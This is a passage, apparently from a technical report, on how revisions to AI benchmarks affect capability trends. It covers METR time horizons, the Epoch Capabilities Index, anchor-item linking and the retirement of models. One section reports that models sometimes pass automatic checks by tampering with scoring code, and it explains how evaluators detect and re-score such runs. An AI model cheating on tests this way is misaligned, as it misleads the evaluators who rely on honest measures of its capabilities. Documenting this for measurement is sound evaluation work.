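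METR could revise its estimates without rerunning any model, because the fit uses only each task's human time, its weight and the share of attempts that succeeded, all of which METR had stored. It could therefore correct the estimates for withdrawn models as easily as those for current ones. METR also publishes these data for both versions, which is why outsiders such as Nguyen and Fithian could fit their own curves.

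The corrected series kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1", so a horizon copied in February and one copied in April can have the same version number but come from different formulas. Every horizon in METR's chart comes from the same procedure, and the page's update log records the correction. The January figures in the tables above predate the correction. An August 2026 copy of METR's questions and answers still gives GPT-5's version 1.0 horizon of about 137 minutes, although version 1.1 put it at 214 minutes in January.

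### Other ways to fit the same marks

The fit was still sensitive to METR's other choices after the penalty was removed. The formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do. Even one such failure counts heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve becomes shallower, which again lengthens the 50% horizon.

When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Similarly, if a short task's answer key wrongly marked correct solutions as failures, fixing it would raise strong models' scores but may shorten their 50% horizons.

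METR fitted several other curves to the same data. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version with a single slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, so estimating a separate slope (β) for each model apparently adds more noise than information. A model's 50% and 80% horizons also come from the same two parameters. METR (2026) notes that a model's 80% horizon can therefore go down when it improves on tasks it rarely solves.

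These choices matter most for the strongest model at the time, because it has the fewest tasks beyond its horizon. Estimates of how long tasks take humans cause a similar problem. Before the November update, the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and some tasks were probably among the longest because their times had been overestimated. Capping every task at eight hours reduced recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%, and older models' by less. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

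### Runs in which the model cheated

A model can pass a task's automatic check without doing the work, for example by tampering with the scoring code. METR looks for such runs before it publishes a horizon. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to re-score.

A simple example shows how far this can move a horizon. Suppose a suite contains only one-hour and eight-hour tasks, and a model succeeds on 80% of its attempts at the one-hour tasks and 50% at the eight-hour tasks. The fitted curve passes through both points, so the 50% horizon is eight hours. Reviewers then find that the model cheated in a fifth of its successful eight-hour runs, or 10% of all its eight-hour attempts.

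| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 50% | 8.0 hours |
| Leave out | 44% | 6.0 hours |
| Count as failures | 40% | 5.0 hours |

Re-scoring one attempt in ten shortens the horizon by more than a third. The effect is this large because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small drop in the success rate moves the 50% point to much shorter tasks. METR's real suite has tasks of many lengths, which should reduce the effect of re-scoring a few runs.

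Counting cheating as failure treats the horizon as a measure of useful work, which is a sensible choice. Excluding runs with cheating assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as it did in its other attempts. An evaluator who switches rules changes the criterion, and the trend will shift most where cheating is most common.

The people and programs that look for cheating are also part of the grader. If reviewers had caught only half of the cheating runs in the example and counted those as failures, the horizon would be about six hours instead of five. A better detector can lower new models' horizons relative to those of old models whose runs were checked less thoroughly. To apply the new standard to old models, METR would need their full session records.

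Revising the tasks can have the same effect as re-scoring. Some changes in version 1.1 closed off ways to cheat, so a model that had used one would lose its credit on the revised task even if no reviewer had noticed the cheating.

### The update of November 2026

By late 2026 the best models were too capable for version 1.1 to measure well. On 20 November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the leading models doubles every 3.6 months.

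That doubling time is about 110 days, between the January figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so it is not enough on its own to conclude that progress has sped up or slowed down. Within version 1.1, moving the start of the trend from 2023 to 2024 shortened the doubling time by 42 days, which is more than the gap between the new figure and either January figure.

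Comparing individual models across the two suites would be riskier. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on version 1.1, so GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of a working week (about 40 hours), appears to be 1.7 doublings ahead. Version 1.1 had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, or 0.6 of a doubling, with no change in the model. If the new suite raised the horizons of strong models by the same amount, over a third of the apparent lead would come from the change in tasks.

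METR also added tasks that a program cannot grade, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Earlier versions contained only tasks with clear criteria that a program could apply. Staff judged the designs, and none was good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Combining both kinds of task in one time horizon would change the grader and the criterion at the same time, so it is better to report results on the judgment tasks as a separate series.

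The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, which makes the absolute horizons less certain. When METR compared its earlier estimates with measured times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of about three for a single person's measured time.

### Errors in human times

Nine days after METR's update, ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tested whether this uncertainty in human times affects the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the task lengths, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

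The horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's human times come only from people who succeeded, who are probably faster than the rest. Including failed attempts lengthens the estimated task times, and it raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

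METR had found an error that could work in the opposite direction. Random noise in the estimates of task length tends to exaggerate the longest tasks, because some rank among the longest only because they were overestimated. METR roughly calculated that removing the noise might shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. Even if only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were cut by 30%, the doubling time between the first GPT-4 and that model would lengthen by only 8 or 9%, in line with ErnestScribbler's result.

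The algebra shows why the doubling time holds up so well. Suppose that the correct length of a task with recorded length t is c × t^k. Refitting the curve with the correct lengths turns a horizon of h into c × h^k, and its logarithm becomes

log c + k log h.

The constant c moves the whole trend line up or down. If every human time is half what it should be, correcting them doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time the same. Only k changes the slope, and the doubling time is divided by it. An error therefore affects the measured rate of progress only if it is proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones.

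ErnestScribbler identified one possible error of this kind but could not test for it. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than the people who did the short tasks would have needed. If the one-minute tasks have the right length but the eight-hour tasks would have taken those people 16 hours, with the error growing steadily in between, then k is 1.11 and a doubling time of 131 days becomes 118. Checking for this error requires knowing who attempted which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that data.

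## Linking scores across versions with statistical models

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1. Placing the other 19 on the new scale requires estimating what they would have scored, usually starting with a bridge model.

### Splicing two series through a bridge model

Suppose a bridge model scored 40% on version 1 of a benchmark and 50% on version 2. Another model scored 70% on version 1, and nobody can run it again. An analyst could estimate its version 2 score by adding the bridge model's 10-point rise to 70%, or by multiplying 70% by 50/40 = 1.25.

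Another option is to shift the score on the log-odds scale. The odds of a score p are p/(1 − p), and adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The bridge model's odds rose from 0.67 to 1, a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the third model's odds of 2.33 by the same factor gives 3.5, which is a score of 77.8%.

The last column shows the gain to a newer model that scored 90% on version 2.

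| Splice | Third model on version 2 | Gain to the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 points | 80.0% | 10.0 points |
| Multiply by 1.25 | 87.5% | 2.5 points |
| Multiply the odds by 1.5 | 77.8% | 12.2 points |

Each splice suits a different kind of revision. Multiplying is right if the maintainers removed items that no model could pass. Adding a constant is right if the repaired items give every model about the same number of extra marks. Shifting the log-odds suits a revision that makes the whole test easier. It also never gives a score above 100%, whereas multiplying would turn 85% into 106%.

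Linking methods can be tested on real scores from the two versions of Humanity's Last Exam. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 19.9% on the original version and 29.0% on the corrected one. If Grok is the only model used to link the versions, the predicted corrected score for Gemini 3 Pro is 49.5% when Grok's gain is added in percentage points, 52.7% when it is added in log-odds, and 58.9% when it is applied as a ratio. Gemini's actual score was 48.2%. Adding percentage points was the most accurate here because all the models did about equally well on the repaired questions.

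That success does not extend to much weaker models. For a model that scored 3% on the original exam, adding Grok's rise gives 12%, while the other two splices give between 4% and 5%. None of the bridge models scored near 3%, so their results do not show which estimate is right.

Several bridge models at least show how much the shift varies. The seven models with both scores gained 9.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. For an eighth model of similar ability, adding 9.0 points would typically miss by about 1.4 points. But a better formula doesn't help when the bridge model is unlike the model being converted. In the FrontierCode revision, converting SWE-2's score through Claude Opus 5.5 overestimates it by 17 or 18 points with any of the three splices.

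### Item response theory and anchor items

School testing has a more general method, item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers an item correctly is

P = σ(α(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here b is the item's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how sharply the item separates weak test-takers from strong ones. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If all items have the same slope, the formula is the Rasch model, which has the same form as Arena's rating formula with the item as the opponent.

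Because difficulty and ability are separate parameters, two groups can take different tests and still be placed on one scale, provided the tests share some items, called anchor items. The analyst fits the model to each group's results separately, setting the group's average ability to zero, and then compares the anchors' difficulties. If the anchors look easier in the second group, that group must be more able, because the items themselves are the same.

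Suppose two versions of a benchmark share five items, all with a slope of 1. The items are 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 units easier for the new models than for the old ones, with difficulty measured relative to the average model in each group. The mean, 1.1, is the estimated gain in ability. A gain of that size would raise a model's chance of answering an item correctly from 50% to 75%.

The five shifts should have been equal, apart from sampling noise, if the items had kept their relative difficulty. Their scatter gives the link error, the uncertainty that comes from having used these particular anchors. With L anchors, shifts dᵢ and a mean shift d̄,

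link error = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (L(L − 1))].

The squared deviations add up to 0.40, so the link error is √(0.40/20) = 0.14. This error alone gives the new score of 75% a standard error of nearly 3 points. Twenty anchors with the same scatter would halve the link error to 0.07.

Testing more models does not reduce it. The link error moves all the old models together relative to all the new ones, so it doesn't average out when an analyst fits a trend line. PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, therefore includes it in the standard error of changes between surveys:

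standard error of a change = √(SE² of the old score + SE² of the new score + link error²).

The formula measures only how much the changes in difficulty vary across anchors. If every anchor becomes easier by the same amount for some reason other than ability, the estimated gain is wrong but the link error does not increase. This is a serious risk in AI, because public items can end up in the training data of newer models. If the new models in the example had memorised enough to make all five anchors 0.5 units easier, the true gain would be 0.6 instead of the estimated 1.1, and the link error would still be 0.14. The formula would also fail to detect the effect of a harness that helps all models equally on all anchors.

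Many revised benchmarks already contain anchor items. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1–3, leaving 172 unchanged. With stored results on those 172 problems, an evaluator could place a withdrawn model on the version 2 scale without running it again. The link would hold only if the harness had stayed the same, but Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold between versions.

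### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item-by-item marks are often unavailable, but overall scores are easy to find. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treated whole benchmarks as if they were items. Their formula for a model's score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that made the squared prediction errors small. The fit uses no release dates and no information about training.

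This method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new scores arrive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with the benchmarks WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
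| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A 20-point rise in score can therefore mean quite different amounts of progress depending on the benchmark.

As with Arena's ratings, the scores alone do not determine the overall level of the scale. They do not determine its unit either, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves all the predictions the same. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

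These anchor models do a different job from anchor items, since they only choose the zero and the unit. They still affect every published value. Say a fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.8 on its internal scale, GPT-5 at 2.6 and a new model at 3.2. The new model's ECI is

130 + 20 × (3.2 − 1.8)/(2.6 − 1.8) = 165.

If later data raise GPT-5's internal estimate to 2.7 and change nothing else, the new model's ECI drops to 161, while that of a model estimated at 1.0 rises from 110 to 112. The further a model is from the anchors, the more its ECI moves when the estimated gap between the anchors changes.

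### How overlapping benchmarks connect distant years

The ECI can compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. Suppose a 2023 model scores 30% on benchmark X and a 2024 model scores 70%. If X has a slope of 1, the 2024 model is ahead by the difference in log-odds, which is 1.7 units. On a harder benchmark Y, also with a slope of 1, the 2024 model scores 20% and a 2025 model scores 60%, a lead of 1.8 units. The 2025 model is then 3.5 units ahead of the 2023 model, and its expected score on X is 93%, even though it was never tested on X.

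Errors accumulate with each step. If each step has an independent standard error of 0.3, the total has a standard error of 0.42 after two steps and 0.85 after eight. The total also depends on the slopes. If the true slope of Y were 2, the second step would be only 0.90 units and the total 2.59. An analyst can estimate Y's slope only from models whose spacing is known from other benchmarks, so a few shared models are not enough.

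Shared models are also much less useful when their scores are extreme. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, give the standard formula for how much an item reveals about a model's ability, α²p(1 − p), where α is the item's discrimination and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. An item that a model has a 99% chance of solving provides 4% as much information as one it has a 50% chance of solving. Running today's best models on a saturated benchmark from 2022 would therefore fill a gap in the data but add little to the link. Epoch AI accordingly includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after adjustment.

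Even so, the 1,324 scores in the original paper fill only 19% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Overlap is smallest for early models, and the ECI excludes models released before 2023. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader objected that excluding them makes it hard to judge how well the method will work when current benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI's staff replied that they could technically include older models, but that the estimates would be noisy and possibly misleading.

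### When a benchmark in the index is revised

The index can treat a revised benchmark as the same benchmark or as a new one. Suppose version 1 has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, so a model with an ECI of 150 scores 50%. After faulty items are repaired, the same model scores 65%.

If the analyst keeps one entry for both versions, with a difficulty of 150, a score of 65% implies an ECI of 156. Judged by this benchmark alone, models that took only version 2 would look 6 points too capable. In practice, the fitted difficulty would probably fall between those of the two versions, so old models would look a little too weak and new ones too strong. Including other benchmarks reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

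With a separate entry, version 2 gets its own difficulty of about 144 and the false gain disappears. But the fit has to estimate this difficulty from models whose capability is known from elsewhere, and the estimate is poor if few such models have been tested on version 2.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately. It also rescales scores on the old version to account for faulty problems, which make up 43% of Tiers 1–3. A score of 57% on those tiers counts as perfect, so a raw 40% becomes 70%. Without this step, marks lost to faulty problems would bias the fit towards higher difficulty or lower capability. The adjustment assumes that models earn nothing on the faulty problems, which is only roughly true.

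When a model has scores on both versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses only the new one. No model in the fit then has scores on both, so the versions' relative difficulty is estimated entirely from other benchmarks. This discards the most direct evidence of how the versions differ. But Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones effectively doubles its weight. Keeping both scores at half weight would be one way to compare the versions directly without counting FrontierMath twice.

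### Why published values move

The ECI comes from a joint fit, so a model's value may shift slightly even if its own data have not changed, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch AI may also revisit the two anchors.

The shifts can be as large as the gaps between leading models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On 23 October 2026, Epoch AI reported Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 and GPT-6 Astra above it, tied for first place, so both had risen. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a gain of 10 points over the 164 first published for Claude Fable 5.1 but only 8 over the October score. As with Chatbot Arena, a trend should use values from a single download.

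The index has also changed since its launch. It began with nearly 40 benchmarks and now has 59, covering 264 models. In one of the original checks, Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Repeating that check with today's ECI would be partly circular, because METR's time horizons have since been added to the index's inputs.

In 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says one reason for the change was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new fit assumes that observed scores follow a beta distribution, which cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first changes these to 0.1% and 99.9%.

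Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that changing the limit used to clip perfect scores changes how strongly such a score pulls a model's estimate upward, even though the model's performance is the same. This happens because the beta formula responds to the log-odds of the recorded score, which are 6.9 at 99.9% and 4.6 at 99%. The limit also does not depend on the number of questions, although 20 correct answers out of 20 are much weaker evidence of near-perfection than 2,000 out of 2,000.

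### How stable the trend is

Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability of record-setting models rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then varied the data.

| Data used | Units per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, from 2023 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Random subsets of benchmarks (median of 100) | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.64 |
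| Earlier models included | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.46 |

The trend does not depend heavily on any one benchmark. Changing which benchmark fixed the scale made little difference, and requiring fewer scores per model mainly produced more outliers. Including models from before 2023 lowered the estimated rate of progress by nearly a quarter. Progress may have been slower then, or the lower rate may be an artifact of the links between scores, which are weakest in those years. The data are not sufficient to separate the two explanations.

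Another check compared benchmarks that developers report in their publicity with those they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

These checks are less informative about version breaks. Many of the external scores come from different harnesses, and dropping benchmarks at random would not reveal a harness improvement that affected most benchmarks at about the same time. The fit is also too loose to recover individual scores precisely. Its mean squared error corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the version break in Humanity's Last Exam. The index is much better suited to measuring a trend over several years than to estimating what one withdrawn model would have scored on a revised test.

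### One number for many skills

The ECI assumes that one number describes a model's capability, but models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, several Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

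This affects linking when the shared benchmarks cover only some skills. Suppose a new model is 1.5 units better than an old one at coding and 0.5 units better at understanding images. The index will show a gain of 1.5 if only coding benchmarks link the two models, and 0.5 if only image benchmarks do. A shift towards coding tests over the years could therefore steepen the trend even if every score were accurate.

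The index's single number predicts most scores reasonably well, explaining on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 of them. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, scaled to match the general one. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it in software engineering, with 164 to Fable's 167. Separate indices avoid mixing skills, but each has fewer benchmarks to link generations of models. Epoch AI requires a model to have at least two scores in a field, which is few for linking models across several years.

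### Whether the units are equal

A 10-point rise in the ECI may not represent the same amount of progress at every level. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that this equality comes from the choice of curve.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve counts a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as one unit each. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the second rise about two-thirds as large as the first. Yet the two models fitted the data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the line.

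An analyst can stretch some parts of the capability scale and compress others, then bend each benchmark's curve to match, without changing any predicted score. Only the requirement that all benchmarks share one curve shape rules this out. The data can partly test that requirement, because badly wrong spacing would produce inconsistent results across overlapping benchmarks. But benchmark scores are noisy enough that two quite different shapes can both fit the data.

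Any such stretching leaves the order of the models and the predictions of missing scores unchanged, but it can change whether progress appears to have accelerated. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply and the fit underestimates their slopes, steady progress would look like acceleration, because a given difference in log-odds is divided by a slope that is too small. The study's detection method also found acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none.

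METR's time horizons showed a similar acceleration, with doubling times falling from seven months to four. This supports the finding with a different set of tasks, although METR's method also uses a logistic curve and could share some of the same distortion.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Time horizons may still have the problem of arbitrary units, even though an hour is the same length on every task. METR's fit assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but in their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian found that it barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30.

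They began with a version of METR's formula in which all models share one slope. They then replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, which could rise at different rates but never fall. A fuller statistical model also let each task's difficulty differ from the value on the curve, and let tasks from the same family differ from it in similar ways. It also accounted for the tendency of repeated attempts to agree. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

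Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flat stretch of the curve was an accident of the sample by fitting their models to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the rest, repeating this for each fifth. Both new models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, though some of the differences were small and could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

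The long-run trend holds despite the flat region. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability without converting it to minutes, the rescaled values were almost identical to METR's published horizons. They suggest that METR's straight-line fit may have been measuring general ability on these tasks, with minutes as an approximate label.

Because of the flat region, replacing a 10-minute task with another 10-minute task does not guarantee the same difficulty. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports similar evidence from 1,676 tasks, where difficulty for AI predicted human completion time only moderately (correlation 0.42). Unchanged tasks are a safer link between versions. METR's version 1.1 kept 115 tasks with their original definitions, enough to serve as anchors if the change of harness did not alter their difficulty.

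### Predicting a full score from a few items

An evaluator who can still run an old model, but not on a whole new benchmark, can run it on a few chosen items and predict its marks on the rest. The evaluator first estimates each item's difficulty and slope from the results of newer models that have taken the full benchmark. The old model's answers to the chosen items then give an estimate of its ability, which the formula uses to predict the remaining marks.

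Krumdick and colleagues tested this approach with 65 models and 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They repeatedly set aside 10 models and fitted the item parameters to the other 55. Their method estimates several abilities for each model instead of one, and picks each new item based on the model's answers so far. When it predicted a model's scores on 112 tasks the model had not attempted, the average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128.

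They also considered how much text each item needs, since some need far more than others. Favouring items that need less text cut the total required to reach an average error of 7 points from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. That would make it practical to test an old model shortly before its developer withdraws it.

For a single revised benchmark, the saving is smaller than it appears, because a random sample of about 33 items from the new version would also give an average error of 7 points for a model with a true score of 50%, without a statistical model. Choosing items carefully saves more when an evaluator wants to link an old model to many benchmarks at once.

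An error of 6 or 7 points is also large compared with many version breaks. Part of it comes from noise in the scores that Krumdick and colleagues tried to predict, because each score was based on only 128 items. If a model's true accuracy were 50%, a prediction of exactly 50% would still miss its measured score by about 3.5 points on average.

Krumdick and colleagues split their models at random, so the 10 test models usually had close relatives among the other 55. Their main analysis also left out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too. A harder test for trends would be to fit the items on recent models, predict the scores of a few much older models that still run, and then give those older models the full benchmark to check the predictions.

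## The bias that remains when old models cannot be re-scored

A model must still run to be tested on even a few items. If nobody can run an old model or re-mark its answers, its old score usually stays on the chart beside newer scores from a revised benchmark. The fitted trend then mixes progress with the effect of the revision.

### Why old models drop out

Most commercial models are available for only a few years. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of the 50 language models that biomedical researchers used most. The median time from an article's publication to the model's retirement was 538 days. In 42% of the mentions, the model was already gone when the article came out or was due to retire within two years. Some models disappear within months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested fifteen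 hosted models in May and June 2026, and ten had disappeared by mid-August.

Some old models still run but cannot use the new harness, as was the case for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when METR revised its time horizons. New models can also fail on an old harness. When *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* sent one prompt to 11 current models, eight failed under a tight output limit but gave valid answers under a generous one. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which uses up a tight limit. An old harness may also rely on settings that are no longer available. Since October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's API has rejected any request that sets the temperature, so a harness that sets it to zero no longer works with that version.

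Other old models are not re-scored because running them again takes too many resources. METR runs each task six times per model and often has to restart runs when its systems break or a task needs fixing. After its May 2026 update, it still had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so re-running old models competes with testing new ones.

Stored answers can be re-scored without running the model again, but many evaluators kept only the scores. Even when the answers are available, the original grader may not be. *CARE-MH* (2026) could not fully reproduce the results of MentalChat16K, a mental health benchmark, because developers had withdrawn the judge models it originally used. With the same data, prompts and tested models, newer judges gave substantially different results on nearly all metrics.

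### What developers preserve

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice for public models, and Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days. The earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, is 9 November 2027.

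These schedules cover all seven models whose METR horizons under both versions appear earlier. The dates for the GPT-4 models come from *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a customer notice from the automation service Make. The other dates come from the developers.

| Model | Withdrawal from the developer's standard API |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | By 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | By 26 March 2026 |
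| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 June 2026 |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 |

METR published version 1.1 in January 2026, about two months before the last GPT-4 model was retired. Unless METR already has the results or gets special access, it has only weeks left to use o3, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 as a link to the suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model may stay available there longer.

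In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. OpenAI's deprecation policy contains no similar promise.

But keeping the weights doesn't give outsiders a model to test. Anthropic says the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It hopes to make past models available again at some point but has set no date.

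The exception so far is Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic retired in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paid users can still use the model and that others can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. Evaluators could therefore run this March 2024 model on each new version of a benchmark. Anthropic has not promised the same for its other models, and scoring a single model on both versions cannot show how much a revision's effect varies between models.

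Open-weight models are the safest bridge models because, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out, anyone with enough computing power can run a known version. Evaluators can choose a few from each stage of progress and store the weights with the software that runs them. They will still lack bridge models at the frontier for periods when the best models were closed.

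### The case of GPT-4 Turbo

METR's revision shows how large the bias can be, because METR was able to re-run GPT-4 Turbo. The table compares the two versions with what an analyst would have found if GPT-4 Turbo had no longer been available. Horizons are in minutes, and the two releases are just over two years apart.

| Horizons used | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude Opus 4.5 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
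| Version 1.0 for both | 8.5 | 289 | 5.1 | 4.8 months |
| Version 1.1 for both | 3.6 | 320 | 6.5 | 3.8 months |
| Version 1.0 joined to version 1.1 | 8.5 | 320 | 5.2 | 4.7 months |

The joined figure is nearly a month longer than the one from version 1.1 alone, an error of 24%. It leaves out GPT-4 Turbo's lower horizon, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference between the versions. Because the joined figure is very close to the old one, an analyst might wrongly conclude that the new tasks had confirmed the old rate of progress.

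These two models show that one missing re-run can hide most of a revision's effect, but two models are too few to show how large the bias usually is. With GPT-5 as the newer model, the doubling time is 5.2 months on version 1.0, 3.6 months on version 1.1 and 4.5 months when scores from the two versions are joined, so joining them hides a bit more than half of the difference.

A doubling time estimated from two models is also very imprecise. METR's 95% intervals are 1.6 to 7.5 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo's new horizon and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's. If the two errors are independent, the doubling time on version 1.1 could be from about 3.1 to 5.0 months, a range that includes all three figures in the table. These intervals are of little use, though, for judging the effect of switching between two overlapping suites.

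The comparison also cannot show which version is right. GPT-4 Turbo's drop counts as 1.2 doublings in the trend, but it lies in the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found, so it could come from only a few tasks.

Keeping an old model's original score can also exaggerate progress. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates this with invented scores for a benchmark whose new version allows more time per task. GPT-4o scores 90.9% on the old version and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on the new one, an apparent gain of 4.6 points. The gain is 3.5 points if both models are tested on the new version and 3.1 if both are tested on the old one. Keeping the old score exaggerates progress if the revision would have raised it, as with the corrected answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, and hides progress if the revision would have lowered it.

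### Why the trend since 2019 barely moved

METR's longest trend starts with GPT-2 in 2019. Its doubling time stayed at 196 days in version 1.1. For that version, METR combined the old time horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models, and marked the three old points on its chart.

That agreement looks reassuring, but the joined trend could hardly have come out differently. When horizons change, the slope of a least-squares line changes by

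Σ(tᵢ − t̄)Δᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where tᵢ is a model's release date, t̄ is the average date and Δᵢ is the change in the model's horizon, in doublings. A model that keeps its old estimate has Δᵢ = 0, so it adds nothing to the top of the fraction. It still adds to the bottom, and by far the most if its date is a long way from the average.

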